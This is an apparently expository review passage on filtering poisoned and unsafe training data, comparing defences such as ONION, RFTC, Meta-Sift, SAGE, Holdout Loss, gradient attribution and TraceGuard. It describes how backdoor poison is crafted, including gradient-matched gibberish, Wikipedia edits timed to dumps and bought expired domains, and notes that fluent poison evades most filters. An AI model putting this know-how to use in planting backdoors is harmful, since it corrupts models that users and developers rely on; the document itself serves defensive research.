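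A perplexity filter can catch a strange word if it examines words one at a time. ONION, a method from 2021, deletes each word in turn and measures how much the sentence's perplexity changes. If deleting a word makes the sentence much easier to predict, the word may be a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ONION on three fine-tuning datasets with meaningless letter pairs as triggers. ONION caught all the poisoned examples, but its false positive rates were 59%, 77% and 85%.

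This is the problem of multiple chances described in the previous section. Almost any sentence contains a word whose removal makes the rest more predictable. Chen and colleagues used a cutoff of zero, which flags even a tiny improvement. A higher cutoff would produce fewer false alarms but might miss some triggers, and their results don't show how many.

### Garbled poison in a pretraining corpus

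Among these experiments, only *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models from scratch and tested a filter on the poison. Its method is meant to let a dataset's owner prove that someone trained a model on the data. The owner chooses a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens. If a model completes the prompt with the response far more often than expected by chance, it was almost certainly trained on the data.

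Unusually, neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data. The team searched for other strings of tokens that would change the model in nearly the same way. When a model trains on a text, the gradient gives the direction in which its parameters should move. For each poisoned text, the search maximised

cos(∇L_secret, ∇L_poison)

where ∇L_secret is the gradient for the secret response after the secret prompt, and ∇L_poison is the gradient for the poisoned text. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

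The experiments used models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, pretrained on 5 to 10 billion tokens, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the data. In the strongest result, the largest model produced so many of the secret tokens that the probability of a coincidence was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Its accuracy on standard tests did not change noticeably. A developer could not have found the secret by searching the corpus for it.

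The poisoned texts were easy to recognise, however, because the search turned them into a jumble of words, fragments and punctuation, which Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise. They ran a ready-made quality classifier from NVIDIA on the poisoned dataset, and it rated every poisoned text as low quality, a recall of 100%. They do not report how much of the clean text received the same rating, and a classifier that rated everything as low quality would have had the same recall.

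Even so, this is one of the more transferable results, because a fixed classifier scores each document separately and its recall does not fall when the poison becomes rarer. The classifier may have learnt from graded examples instead of a comparison between reference text and pool text, in which case the result does not directly test the likelihood ratio. The team also planted the poison in collections that other developers had already curated, whereas an attacker on the open web would have had to get past that filtering too.

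In the same experiment, Bouaziz and colleagues report that the poison had an average perplexity of 8.6, with a minimum of 6.2, and conclude that a perplexity filter would catch it. The figures as printed do not support that conclusion. The paper gives no perplexity for clean text, and 8.6 would be low even for fluent prose. Zhang and colleagues used 100 as the threshold for gibberish. The 8.6 may be a cross-entropy in natural logarithms, in which case the perplexity would be e^8.6, or about 5,400, which fits the jumbled texts much better.

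### Comparison with a reference model

Chen and colleagues tested ONION against their own method, RFTC, which first compares each training example with another model's output. They poisoned two Chinese–English translation datasets and one question-answering dataset. The triggers were rare letter pairs, combinations of ordinary interjections, or a particular sentence structure. Each poisoned response contained a fixed rude sentence.

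For translation, a small reference model produces its own translation of the input. RFTC splits the response in the training data into sentences and calculates what share of the word pairs in each sentence also occurs in the reference translation. It treats the example as suspicious if the share for any sentence is below 10%. Judging an example by its lowest-scoring sentence makes it possible to detect a short planted addition in a long, otherwise accurate translation.

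On the translation data, this comparison alone flagged 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples. It also flagged 11% to 15% of the clean ones, because many good translations use different words from the reference model's. RFTC therefore groups the suspicious responses by their vocabulary. Poisoned responses form tight groups because they contain the same sentence, while wrongly flagged ones have little in common. RFTC treats the loosest group as clean and removes the others.

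In the main experiments, with poison at 1% to 5%, the complete method had a recall of 96% to nearly 100% and a false positive rate of 0.0%. Models trained on the filtered data never produced the rude sentence in response to a trigger, while models trained on unfiltered data did so 80% to 99% of the time.

The grouping step needs a fairly high concentration of poison. When Chen and colleagues used it without the reference model on a sample of 10,000 examples, it worked almost perfectly at a poison rate of 5%. At 1%, it removed between 23% and 44% of the clean examples, depending on the trigger. The reference model helps by discarding most of the clean examples before grouping. If it flags all the poison and 15% of the rest, the poisoned share of the examples to be grouped rises from 1% to about 6%. Even so, the full method caught only 65% of the poison in one of the tests at 1%.

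In a pool of 100 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, the same first step would raise the share of poison only from one document in 400,000 to one in 60,000. Millions of licences, menus and product descriptions would form much larger groups than the poison. RFTC also removes some groups of legitimate examples when the dataset contains no poison.

Web pages are also difficult to check because they don't come with a question or a foreign-language original. A developer could give the reference model the first half of a page and compare its continuation with the second half. But a page can continue in many reasonable ways, so even an unpoisoned second half would rarely share many word pairs with the model's continuation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with open-ended questions.

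Increasing the reference model's size from 2 million to 22 million parameters cut the share of clean examples flagged from 30% to around 15%, but increasing it further, up to 610 million, made little difference. Giving the reference model a different backdoor, as might happen if its own training data were contaminated, also made almost no difference.

### Repeated phrases and unusual examples

The *PoisonedParrot* experiments also include a filter that needs neither a reference model nor a trusted set. Poisoned examples that contain fragments of the same passage must share some phrases, so Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues looked for repetition. They divided each example into overlapping three-word sequences. An example's score is the largest number x for which at least x of its sequences each occur in at least x other examples. If four of its sequences each occur in four or more other examples,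 but fewer than five occur in five or more, the score is 4. The h-index uses the same calculation to measure how often other papers cite a researcher's work.

The filter removed over 85% of the poisoned examples and less than 20% of the clean ones when the poison used fragments of five to seven words, the most effective kind. It had trouble with shorter fragments, though those also worked less well as an attack. With about 800 poisoned examples among 40,000, catching 85% of them leaves 120 in place, and a false positive rate close to 20% would remove nearly 8,000 clean examples.

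Perplexity under a single outside model could not separate this poison from clean text, but the rest of the dataset contained a usable signal. Cross-entropy difference might detect some of that signal if the pool model had learnt the repeated phrases, though the signal would be weaker in whole web pages, where the fragments would make up a much smaller share of the text than in these 32-word extracts.

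Repetition is less obvious when the planted examples are complete, sensible questions. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied companies that fine-tune models on conversations submitted by users. In their attack, a malicious user submits examples that teach the model to produce training questions when asked about a topic, so that the user can later extract questions other people submitted. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of other people's questions that one model reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8%.

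They tried several anomaly detectors and data filters. The best, an anomaly detector called CVDD, had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines recall R with precision P, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Furukawa and Oprea report that even this detector missed most of the poison, so its recall was below 50%. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so by the formula its recall was at least 23%. If the test used their standard dataset of 100 poisoned and 5,040 benign examples, the false positive rate was below about 2.3%.

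These numbers are poor for a defence but much better than guessing, since flagging every example would give an F1 of 0.04. The detector found some real difference between the planted and ordinary examples, even though each planted example looked like a normal exchange.

### Garbled, repeated and fluent poison

The table sorts the results by the property of the poison that a filter might detect. *PoisonedParrot* appears twice because its examples are fluent individually but repetitive as a group.

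| Poison and filter | Training stage and share of poison | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Garbled** | | | |
| Jumbled tokens, quality classifier (Bouaziz and colleagues) | Pretraining, under 0.005% of tokens | 100% | Not reported |
| Rare letter pairs, ONION (Chen and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, 1% | 100% | 59–85% |
| **Repeated** | | | |
| Fixed sentence, RFTC (Chen and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, 1–5% | 65% to nearly 100% | 0.0% |
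| Fragments of one passage, repeated-phrase filter (Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, 2% | Over 85% for the stronger attacks | Under 20% |
| **Fluent** | | | |
| One wrong phrase, Bitextor (Xu and colleagues) | Translation data, one pair per web page | 65% | 58% |
| Fragments of one passage, perplexity (Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, 2% | High only if most clean text goes too | High |
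| Advertisements, perplexity (Chaudhari and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, 0.25% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Questions by topic, CVDD (Furukawa and Oprea) | Fine-tuning, about 2% | 23–50%, implied by F1 | Under 2.3%, implied by F1 |

Garbled documents are the easiest to remove, and the evidence suggests an ordinary quality filter will catch many of them. This matters for the attack by Souly and colleagues, whose 250 poisoned documents contained long runs of random tokens. Cross-entropy difference can let random gibberish through, so it may not work as well as NVIDIA's classifier.

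The results for repeated poison depend heavily on concentration. A fixed sentence in 1% to 5% of a fine-tuning set is easy to find, but a few hundred poisoned documents make up a far smaller share of a web crawl. The experiments give no reason to expect RFTC or the repeated-phrase filter to keep the same recall and false positive rate at that scale.

Nearly every filter tested failed to catch fluent poison, even when the poison made up a share of the data hundreds or thousands of times larger than an attacker would need in pretraining. The software notes of Hu and colleagues are one example of such poison. None of these tests used a language model trained on a carefully chosen trusted set, so comparison with trusted text might still work better than perplexity under a general model. The comparison would have to detect a difference in subject or style, because the planted documents contain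 no obvious errors.

A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could measure recall and false positives by adding known poisoned documents to a sample of web text, training the two scoring models and counting the poisoned and clean documents on each side of a cutoff. They would need to pretrain a large model for each filter only to find out whether the poisoned documents that passed were enough to make the attack work.

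## Experiments on the reference set: purity, size and known bad examples

Most of the filters researchers have tested on planted poison did not use a trusted set. A developer who adds a trusted set has to keep poison out of it, and most of the evidence on how clean the set must be comes from experiments on images.

### Poison in the trusted set

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) mixed poisoned or wrongly labelled images into the sets of clean images that five defences for image classifiers need. The defences do different jobs, so each has its own measure of success. One measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random backdoored model than to a random clean one.

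| Defence and its job | Bad images in the trusted set | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Recall | 99.95% | 3.1% | 50% |
| MNTD: recognise backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUC | 99.9% | 62.8% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
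| I-BAU: remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net: train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |

Zeng and colleagues summarise this as a dramatic loss with less than 1% poison in the trusted set, but of these five tests, only the one on I-BAU used so little poison. MW-Net still worked fairly well with a fifth of its trusted images mislabelled, beating training without a defence by 12 points.

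I-BAU and Neural Cleanse fail when the trusted set contains poisoned images. Both methods reconstruct a likely trigger, paste it onto some of the trusted images, and fine-tune the model on them to remove the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. A poisoned image in the trusted set carries the real trigger and the attacker's label, so training on it teaches that link again. I-BAU pastes the trigger onto fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, so a few poisoned images outweigh them more easily.

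Cross-entropy difference could in theory be even more sensitive to poison in the trusted set. Suppose a pool of 100 million documents contains 250 near-identical poisoned ones, and a trusted set of 100,000 contains one more. The poison is four times as common in the trusted set as in the pool (one in 100,000 against one in 400,000), so a filter with perfect estimates would rank it as better than typical trusted text. Real scoring models might learn little from one document. But if the trusted set contained enough copies for its model to learn the payload as well as the pool model did, the 7-bit-per-word difference in the earlier invented example would shrink to zero.

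### How poison gets into a trusted set

A random sample from that pool is unlikely to contain poison. A sample of 1,000 documents has a 0.25% chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned documents, and even a sample of 100,000 has only a 22% chance. In the image experiments, poison often made up a tenth of the data or more, so a random sample of any useful size contained some.

The larger risk is that attackers can publish where developers look for trusted text. Wikipedia is a common choice. Its volunteers undo most vandalism, but a copy of the site made before they undo a bad edit will contain that edit. Wikipedia's operator publishes full copies regularly, so an attacker who could predict when an article would be copied would need the edit to survive only briefly. A developer can reduce this risk by accepting only article versions that stood unchallenged for some weeks, though the text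 will be slightly older.

Web addresses that used to be trustworthy can also change hands. LAION-400M and COYO-700M are very large datasets that index images on other people's websites. Carlini and colleagues, cited in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either dataset by buying expired domains. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

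### Checking by hand and by machine

The obvious precaution is to have people inspect the trusted set. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 professional image inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and poisoned 100 pictures in each, using a different attack for each set. They gave each set to three inspectors.

The inspectors caught 92% of the poison when the attacker had changed only the labels, and 89% when the attacker had changed both labels and pictures. They missed over 86% when the attacker had altered the pictures slightly and left the correct labels in place. They also rejected about 9% of the clean pictures. If they rejected clean pictures at that rate under every kind of attack, the set they approved would still be about 1.3% poison in the label-and-picture case, which is more than was needed to disable I-BAU. In the picture-only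 case it would be about 9.5% poison, only slightly less than the 10% they started with.

Documents give a reader more information than CIFAR-10's tiny pictures do. But fluent poison that passes automatic filters resembles the picture-only attacks, because the wording of a planted software note doesn't reveal that it is poisoned.

Five automatic methods did no better. Each gave the images an outlier score, and the researchers kept the 1,000 that looked most normal, 100 from each class. Against every attack, at least one method chose a set with more poisoned images than random selection would have. The worst result came against Narcissus, a backdoor attack that leaves labels correct. One method reconstructed a typical image of each class from a model trained on the poisoned data, then chose the images closest to it. In the class the attacker targeted, all 100 of the chosen images were poisoned,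 presumably because the reconstructed image had picked up features of the trigger.

### Splitting the data against itself

Meta-Sift, the remedy that Zeng and colleagues propose, looks for the subset of the data whose model predicts the remaining data worst. If B is the subset and θ_B the parameters of a model trained on it, the aim is to choose B so as to maximise

Σ L(θ_B, z), summed over the examples z outside B

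where L is the loss. B must contain at least half the data, on the assumption that most of it is clean. Imagine nine photographs of cats with the label "cat" and one of a dog with the same label. A model trained on the nine cats does badly on the dog. If the dog goes into the training half and a cat stays out, the model still does fairly well on the cat, so the total loss is lower. The best split therefore leaves the dog out.

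Finding the best split exactly would mean training a model for every possible split. Meta-Sift instead uses a small network to turn each example's loss into a weight between 0 and 1, and alternates between updating this network and the classifier. Because a single run is noisy, it repeats the process with different random seeds and slightly altered copies of the images, then averages the weights and keeps the highest-weighted images in each class.

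Choosing a small clean set is easier than filtering a whole dataset. A defence often needs a trusted set smaller than 1% of the training data, so Meta-Sift can skip any doubtful example. Zeng and colleagues tested it on four image datasets with twelve attack settings and report that it chose entirely clean sets under a wide range of attacks. Defences worked about as well with these sets as with randomly chosen clean images, and sometimes better.

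Han and colleagues later used Meta-Sift's ranking as a filter, discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked of 50,000 images. This removed at most 21% of the poison. The result doesn't contradict the original one, because they tested different attacks and Meta-Sift was built to find a small clean set, but it does show that a good method for choosing trusted examples can be a poor filter.

Meta-Sift should carry over to text only when a model of clean text predicts the poison poorly, which isn't the case for fluent false claims. Such a model also predicts rare legitimate text poorly, so Meta-Sift would tend to leave that text out too, keeping the trusted set pure but making it narrow.

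### Size and coverage

Earlier image defences assumed very different amounts of trusted data. The frequency detector and MW-Net used 100 examples, while MNTD, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU used 1,000. De-Pois assumes by default that the developer has verified 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5%, or 250 images.

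SAGE works with only 22 verified images. Han and colleagues used two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two poisoned ones. A classifier trained on 22 images would memorise them, so SAGE trains nothing on the verified set. Its network is trained on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, to place pictures of the same kind of object close together. The developer then uses that network unchanged to compare every training image with the 22 verified ones.

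For an image x, let w_j measure its similarity to verified image j, and let g_j be 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The estimated probability that x is poisoned is

ĝ(x) = Σ_j w_j g_j / Σ_j w_j, with w_j = exp(τ × similarity of x and j)

where τ controls how much the closest images dominate. SAGE removes x if ĝ(x) is at least 0.5. With invented numbers, if the two poisoned images have weights of 30 each and the twenty clean ones have weights of 2 each, ĝ is 60/100 = 0.6, and the image goes.

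The main experiments used three attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen picture. Each attack slightly altered 500 of the 50,000 training images and left their labels correct. SAGE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in all nine settings and cut the attacks' success rate, which had been as high as 100%, to 5% or less. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. Han and colleagues call this the false-positive rate, but that term usually means the share of all clean images that were removed, which was between 0.6% and 1.0%.

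Results were weaker in other experiments. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 pictures in 200 classes, recall was 50%, which still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded on 90% to 94% of test images before SAGE was applied and on 13% to 46% afterward.

The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead of taking the same number from each class, they needed about five verified poisons to reach the recall they had reached with two. With random draws, SAGE also removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, compared with 180 to 220 with balanced ones. If 20 images are drawn at random from ten equal classes, at least one class will usually be missing. SAGE then has no clean example from that class to compare with, so even a distant resemblance to a verified poison can cause it to remove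 a clean image.

Balancing a trusted set is easy for CIFAR-10, which has ten known classes of equal size, but harder for web text, because nobody has a complete list of the kinds it includes. A trusted set of thousands of encyclopedia articles may not contain a single recipe or court judgment. Adding more articles would make the estimates for encyclopedia text more exact but wouldn't help with recipes. The set can be small if it only has to adjust an existing model, as in the 2018 translation experiments.

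The two verified poisons are harder to get. In the CIFAR-10 experiments one image in 100 was poisoned, so a perfect inspector would find two after checking about 200. In the pool with 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, finding two would take checking about 800,000. Han and colleagues expect such examples to come from investigations of security incidents, which is more realistic but requires somebody to have already noticed the attack. SAGE was also given examples of the same attack it was meant to detect, and two examples of one backdoor may be little help in finding another.

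### A loss difference for unsafe text

A developer who wants to remove unsafe documents usually knows what they look like and can collect examples. The developer can then use these examples as the reference set and discard the documents closest to them.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested a score of this kind. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining text. One of the six methods they compared, which they call Holdout Loss and credit to Mindermann and colleagues, uses a "canary model" that specialises in harmful documents. It flags a document if the canary model finds it much less surprising than the base model does. In terms of cross-entropy, the score is

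harm(x) = H_base(x) − H_canary(x)

and a high score means removal. If a page has a cross-entropy of 3.2 bits per word under the base model and 2.4 under the canary model, its score is 0.8.

The researchers built the canary model in two ways. One was to fine-tune a base model on harmful documents, which gives the same comparison as *CoLoR-Filter* with harmful text as the target. The other, which needs no training, was to put harmful documents in the prompt of a model that does not refuse requests, so that it would assign higher probability to similar text.

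To compare the methods, the researchers had language models write labelled documents. The harmless ones answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of harmful content and asking it to judge each document worked best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples came second, with 0.94. Holdout Loss was therefore third at best, even though it also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model the researchers considered too expensive for scanning a whole corpus.

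This is the most direct evidence so far on using a difference of losses to filter unsafe pretraining text, but the documents were synthetic. Claude models both wrote and scored them, which could have affected a measure of surprise more than the other methods. The harmless documents also covered chemistry and biology, so a method could not do well just by recognising the subject.

The researchers pretrained a model on data filtered with the small fine-tuned classifier, but not on data filtered with Holdout Loss. Filtering with the classifier lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, this removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. At the same cutoff, performance on general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose did not fall significantly.

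When Chen, Tucker and colleagues combined this classifier with the one that had ranked first on the synthetic documents, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data, the opposite of what they wanted. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. The synthetic ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well any of the methods, including Holdout Loss, would work on a real corpus.

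### How training on a document affects a harmful answer

Holdout Loss measures how much better a model predicts a document after learning from bad examples. Data attribution reverses this and estimates how much better the model would predict a bad example after learning from the document. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) used it to explain why models sometimes become less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data.

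Training for one step on an example z moves the model's parameters from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(z), where ℓ is the loss and η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on a harmful example h changes by

ℓ(h; θ) − ℓ(h; θ′) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(h)⟩

The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. A positive value means training on z makes the harmful answer more likely, even if z is harmless.

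The dot product is the same in either order, so one small training step on h would lower the loss on z as much as a step on z would lower the loss on h. For a canary model that has taken only one such step, Holdout Loss and this form of attribution give approximately the same score. The scores diverge as fine-tuning goes on, or when researchers rescale the gradients. He and colleagues rescaled theirs because the plain dot product favoured short examples, as the undivided log difference had done for Moore and Lewis.

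They averaged the gradients of ten harmful examples, each a request for help with something illegal and an answer that complied. They then paired the same ten requests with safe answers, mostly refusals, and averaged those gradients too. The final score is the difference:

score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

where g(z) is the rescaled gradient of z, and g_harm and g_safe are the two averages. They computed the gradients from only the first ten tokens of each answer, where a model usually shows whether it will comply or refuse.

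The test used Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of instructions and answers from which He and colleagues had removed openly harmful material. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with safety training, on 100 examples at a time and then gave it 520 harmful requests. The table shows how often the model fully complied, as judged by GPT-3.5.

| The 100 examples used for fine-tuning | Alpaca | Dolly |
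|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Closest to harmful answers, no safe answers used | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| Farthest from harmful answers, no safe answers used | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| Highest score with safe answers subtracted | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest score with safe answers subtracted | 3.8% | 17.5% |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples produced a rate of 65.8%, and the model had a rate of 0% before any fine-tuning.

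Without the safe answers, the ranking was useless. On Dolly, the examples farthest from the harmful ones did far more damage than the closest. Subtracting the safe answers corrected the order, probably because it cancels what the two sets of answers share, such as the request and its subject. Moore and Lewis subtracted a general model's scores for a similar reason. The correction was only partial on Dolly, where the 100 examples ranked safest still did more damage than random ones, although the results varied a lot between runs.

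The damaging examples were mostly lists, bullet points and mathematics. Nobody had planted them, and a developer would want to keep them. The experiment measured the effect of 100 examples on their own, so it does not show that removing them from the full dataset would make the model much safer.

### Denoised representations

A harmful example consists mostly of harmless words. In a request for help with a crime, only a few words make it harmful, and the rest is common words like "the" and "please" or true statements about the world. When a method compares whole texts, the harmless words can dominate the comparison. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* identifies this as the main weakness of attribution methods for finding unsafe data.

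Suppose a text's representation has just two numbers, the share of its words that are dangerous and the share that are neutral. (Real representations are lists of thousands of numbers, taken from the model's internal activations or its gradients.) A known bad example with 2 dangerous words out of 20 is (0.1, 0.9), a harmless document is (0, 1), and an unsafe document in which half the words are dangerous is (0.5, 0.5).

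The bad example has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the harmless document but only 0.78 with the unsafe one, so the filter would remove the harmless document first. If the filter ignores the neutral part of the bad example, leaving (1, 0), the similarities become 0 with the harmless document and 0.71 with the unsafe one. If it also ignores the neutral part of the unsafe document, the similarity with that document rises to 1.

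In Denoised Representation Attribution (DRA), the developer collects a small set of unsafe target texts and computes representations of them and of the training examples. DRA reduces the noise from neutral tokens in both sets, and the developer removes the training examples most similar to the targets. The researchers report that DRA significantly improved attribution on two tasks, filtering out jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and detecting gender bias. They also report that it outperformed the best existing methods, most of which rely on moderation classifiers.

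"Denoised" means something different in DRA than in the 2018 score. In the 2018 score, the noise was bad training data, and the denoised model had been trained further on trusted pairs. In DRA, the noise is the harmless part of a harmful text. DRA compares training data with bad examples and does not need a model of clean text.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, address the problem of single examples differently, by replacing the bad example with a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a whole concept. They find this direction with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, or with a tool that splits activations into interpretable features. They report that this improves on attribution based on individual examples.

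### Removing the flagged examples and training again

A filter can find text that looks unsafe without making the model safer, so the best test is to remove the text and retrain. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a small test of this kind, which removed the 30 training examples that each method scored as most unsafe. In one setting, models were safer after removal by LESS, a gradient-based attribution method, than after removal by WildGuard, a moderation classifier.

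The interpretability company Goodfire studied a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. The open OLMo 2 models had picked it up during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* ranked the training pairs by how much they had likely contributed to the behaviour. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the preference training reduced the behaviour by 63%.

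An Alignment Forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reports much weaker results on the instruction data for OLMo models. For most behaviours, none of the attribution methods tested did better than removing examples at random. One behaviour was telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 10% of documents that attribution ranked highest did not make the phrase rarer.

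The post's explanation is that such habits do not depend on particular examples. Models trained only on coding problems after pretraining still showed some of the same habits, including presenting both sides of a question. If the explanation is right, filtering the instruction data could not have removed these habits, however accurate the ranking. In a separate test, the researchers mixed ordinary data with examples known to make a model misbehave broadly. Asking a language model to judge each example worked best, followed by a probe.

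All of these experiments used post-training data. For pretraining, a gradient method would have to compute a gradient for every document in the pool, and each gradient takes about three times as much computation as scoring the document with the same model.

Attribution also needs an example of the behaviour. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested their method on backdoors as well as harmful content. A developer who has caught a backdoored model running an attacker's command could use that output to search for the training documents that caused it. Until someone finds the trigger, the developer has no such output to trace. Attribution is therefore better suited to cleaning a corpus after an incident than to filtering it before the first training run.

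## What happens to rare legitimate text

The simplest way to test whether a filter removes legitimate text because it is rare is to run it on unpoisoned data, where everything it removes is a false positive. Two teams published such tests in 2026, both on filters that don't use a trusted set.

### Filtering clean data

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for collections of captioned images. The filter computes six features for each example, such as whether similar images have similar captions and how often a phrase from the caption recurs in the corpus. It uses these features to rank the examples in five ways, then looks for a group of examples that appear in the top tenth of several rankings. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98% of the poisoned examples and 5% of the clean ones.

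The team then ran it on clean examples from CC3M, a set of captioned web images, and from the training and validation parts of COCO, a set of captioned photographs. They also ran it on a mixture with equal numbers of examples from these three sources and CIRR, an image-search dataset.

| Source | Removed when filtered alone | Removed from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.0% | 41.4% |
| COCO training | 10.0% | 7.1% |
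| COCO validation | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| CIRR | Not reported | 25.8% |
| All four | – | 20.0% |

Some of this loss is built into the method, because TraceGuard always removes some text. If no group stands out, it removes the smallest fraction it considers.

When sources are mixed and ranked together, the filter removes more text from the sources with higher suspicion scores. Suppose source A has 1,000 examples with scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and source B has 1,000 with scores spread evenly from 5 to 15. A filter that removes the top tenth of each source takes 100 examples from each. If it instead removes the top tenth of the mixture, all 200 come from B, which loses a fifth of its examples.

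The total also rose, probably because TraceGuard decides for itself how much to remove. For a candidate fraction p, it takes the top p of the corpus and calculates a contrast c. This is the average number of rankings that place the group's examples in their top tenth, minus the same average for the rest of the corpus. It starts from the fraction with the largest value of

p × (c − 2)

Within one source, examples tend to be odd in different ways, so the contrast c falls quickly as the group grows. In a mixture, a whole source can differ from the others on several features, which keeps c high even for a large group. If the top 5% has a contrast of 3.0 and the top 20% has a contrast of 2.3, the products are 0.05 and 0.06, so the filter starts from the larger group. Li and colleagues report the removal rates but did not test this explanation.

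The two COCO sets contain the same kind of material, which made up half the mixture, and they lost the least. The mixture model of the pool predicts this, since a filter that detects departures from common text also detects uncommon legitimate text. A web crawl mixes far more than four sources, so the 20% figure is probably a better guide to pretraining than the 5% figure.

On text, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, report far fewer false positives. Their filter calculates the gradient of a model's output layer for each fine-tuning example and finds its 16 largest singular values, which measure the strength of the gradient in different directions. If p_j is the j-th value's share of their sum, the score is

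H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j / log 16

The score is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples scored higher than clean ones. Zhao and colleagues think this is because poisoned examples train the model on both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger. The filter plots the distribution of scores and sets its cutoff in the valley between the clean and poisoned peaks, or at 0.7 if there is no clear valley.

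On four clean question-answering datasets, GradSentry removed an average of 2.8% of the examples, while two older filters that look for clusters, GraCeFul and CUBE, removed 21% and 27%. GradSentry's rate was below 1% on three of the datasets but 10.6% on the fourth, WebQA, which consists of questions from web searches. The higher rate may be due to the fallback cutoff of 0.7, which was much too low for WebQA. In tests with planted poison, the best cutoff was about 0.82 for WebQA and 0.75 for the other three.

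Zhao and colleagues tested each dataset separately, and none had more than 5,000 training examples. Their results resemble the single-source column of the TraceGuard table and do not show what GradSentry would remove from a mixture. A single cutoff for all four datasets would probably work worst on WebQA, because its best cutoff differed so much from the others.

### Whose text a filter removes

A filter that compares text with a reference set can also penalise text for differing from that set. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, measured this with a copy of the quality classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. They trained the copy to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages. They used it to score 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools, then compared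 the scores with census data about each school's area.

Schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each difference was modest. With other factors held constant, the average score rose by one percentage point for every 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree, and by about the same amount when home values doubled. A school in an entirely rural county would score about 7 points below one in an entirely urban county. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

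Subject had a much larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher. First- and second-person pronouns such as "I" and "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Among 12,100 essays from an English exam, those about whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 69 points higher than those about whether to travel in a group. The examiners' grades had a correlation of only 0.12 with the score. The comparison between schools did not adjust for subject, so some of the regional gap may reflect what students wrote about rather than how they wrote.

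The classifier gave no protection against false content. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two score distributions. A developer who used this filter against planted claims could therefore discard a student's restaurant review while keeping a fabricated news story.

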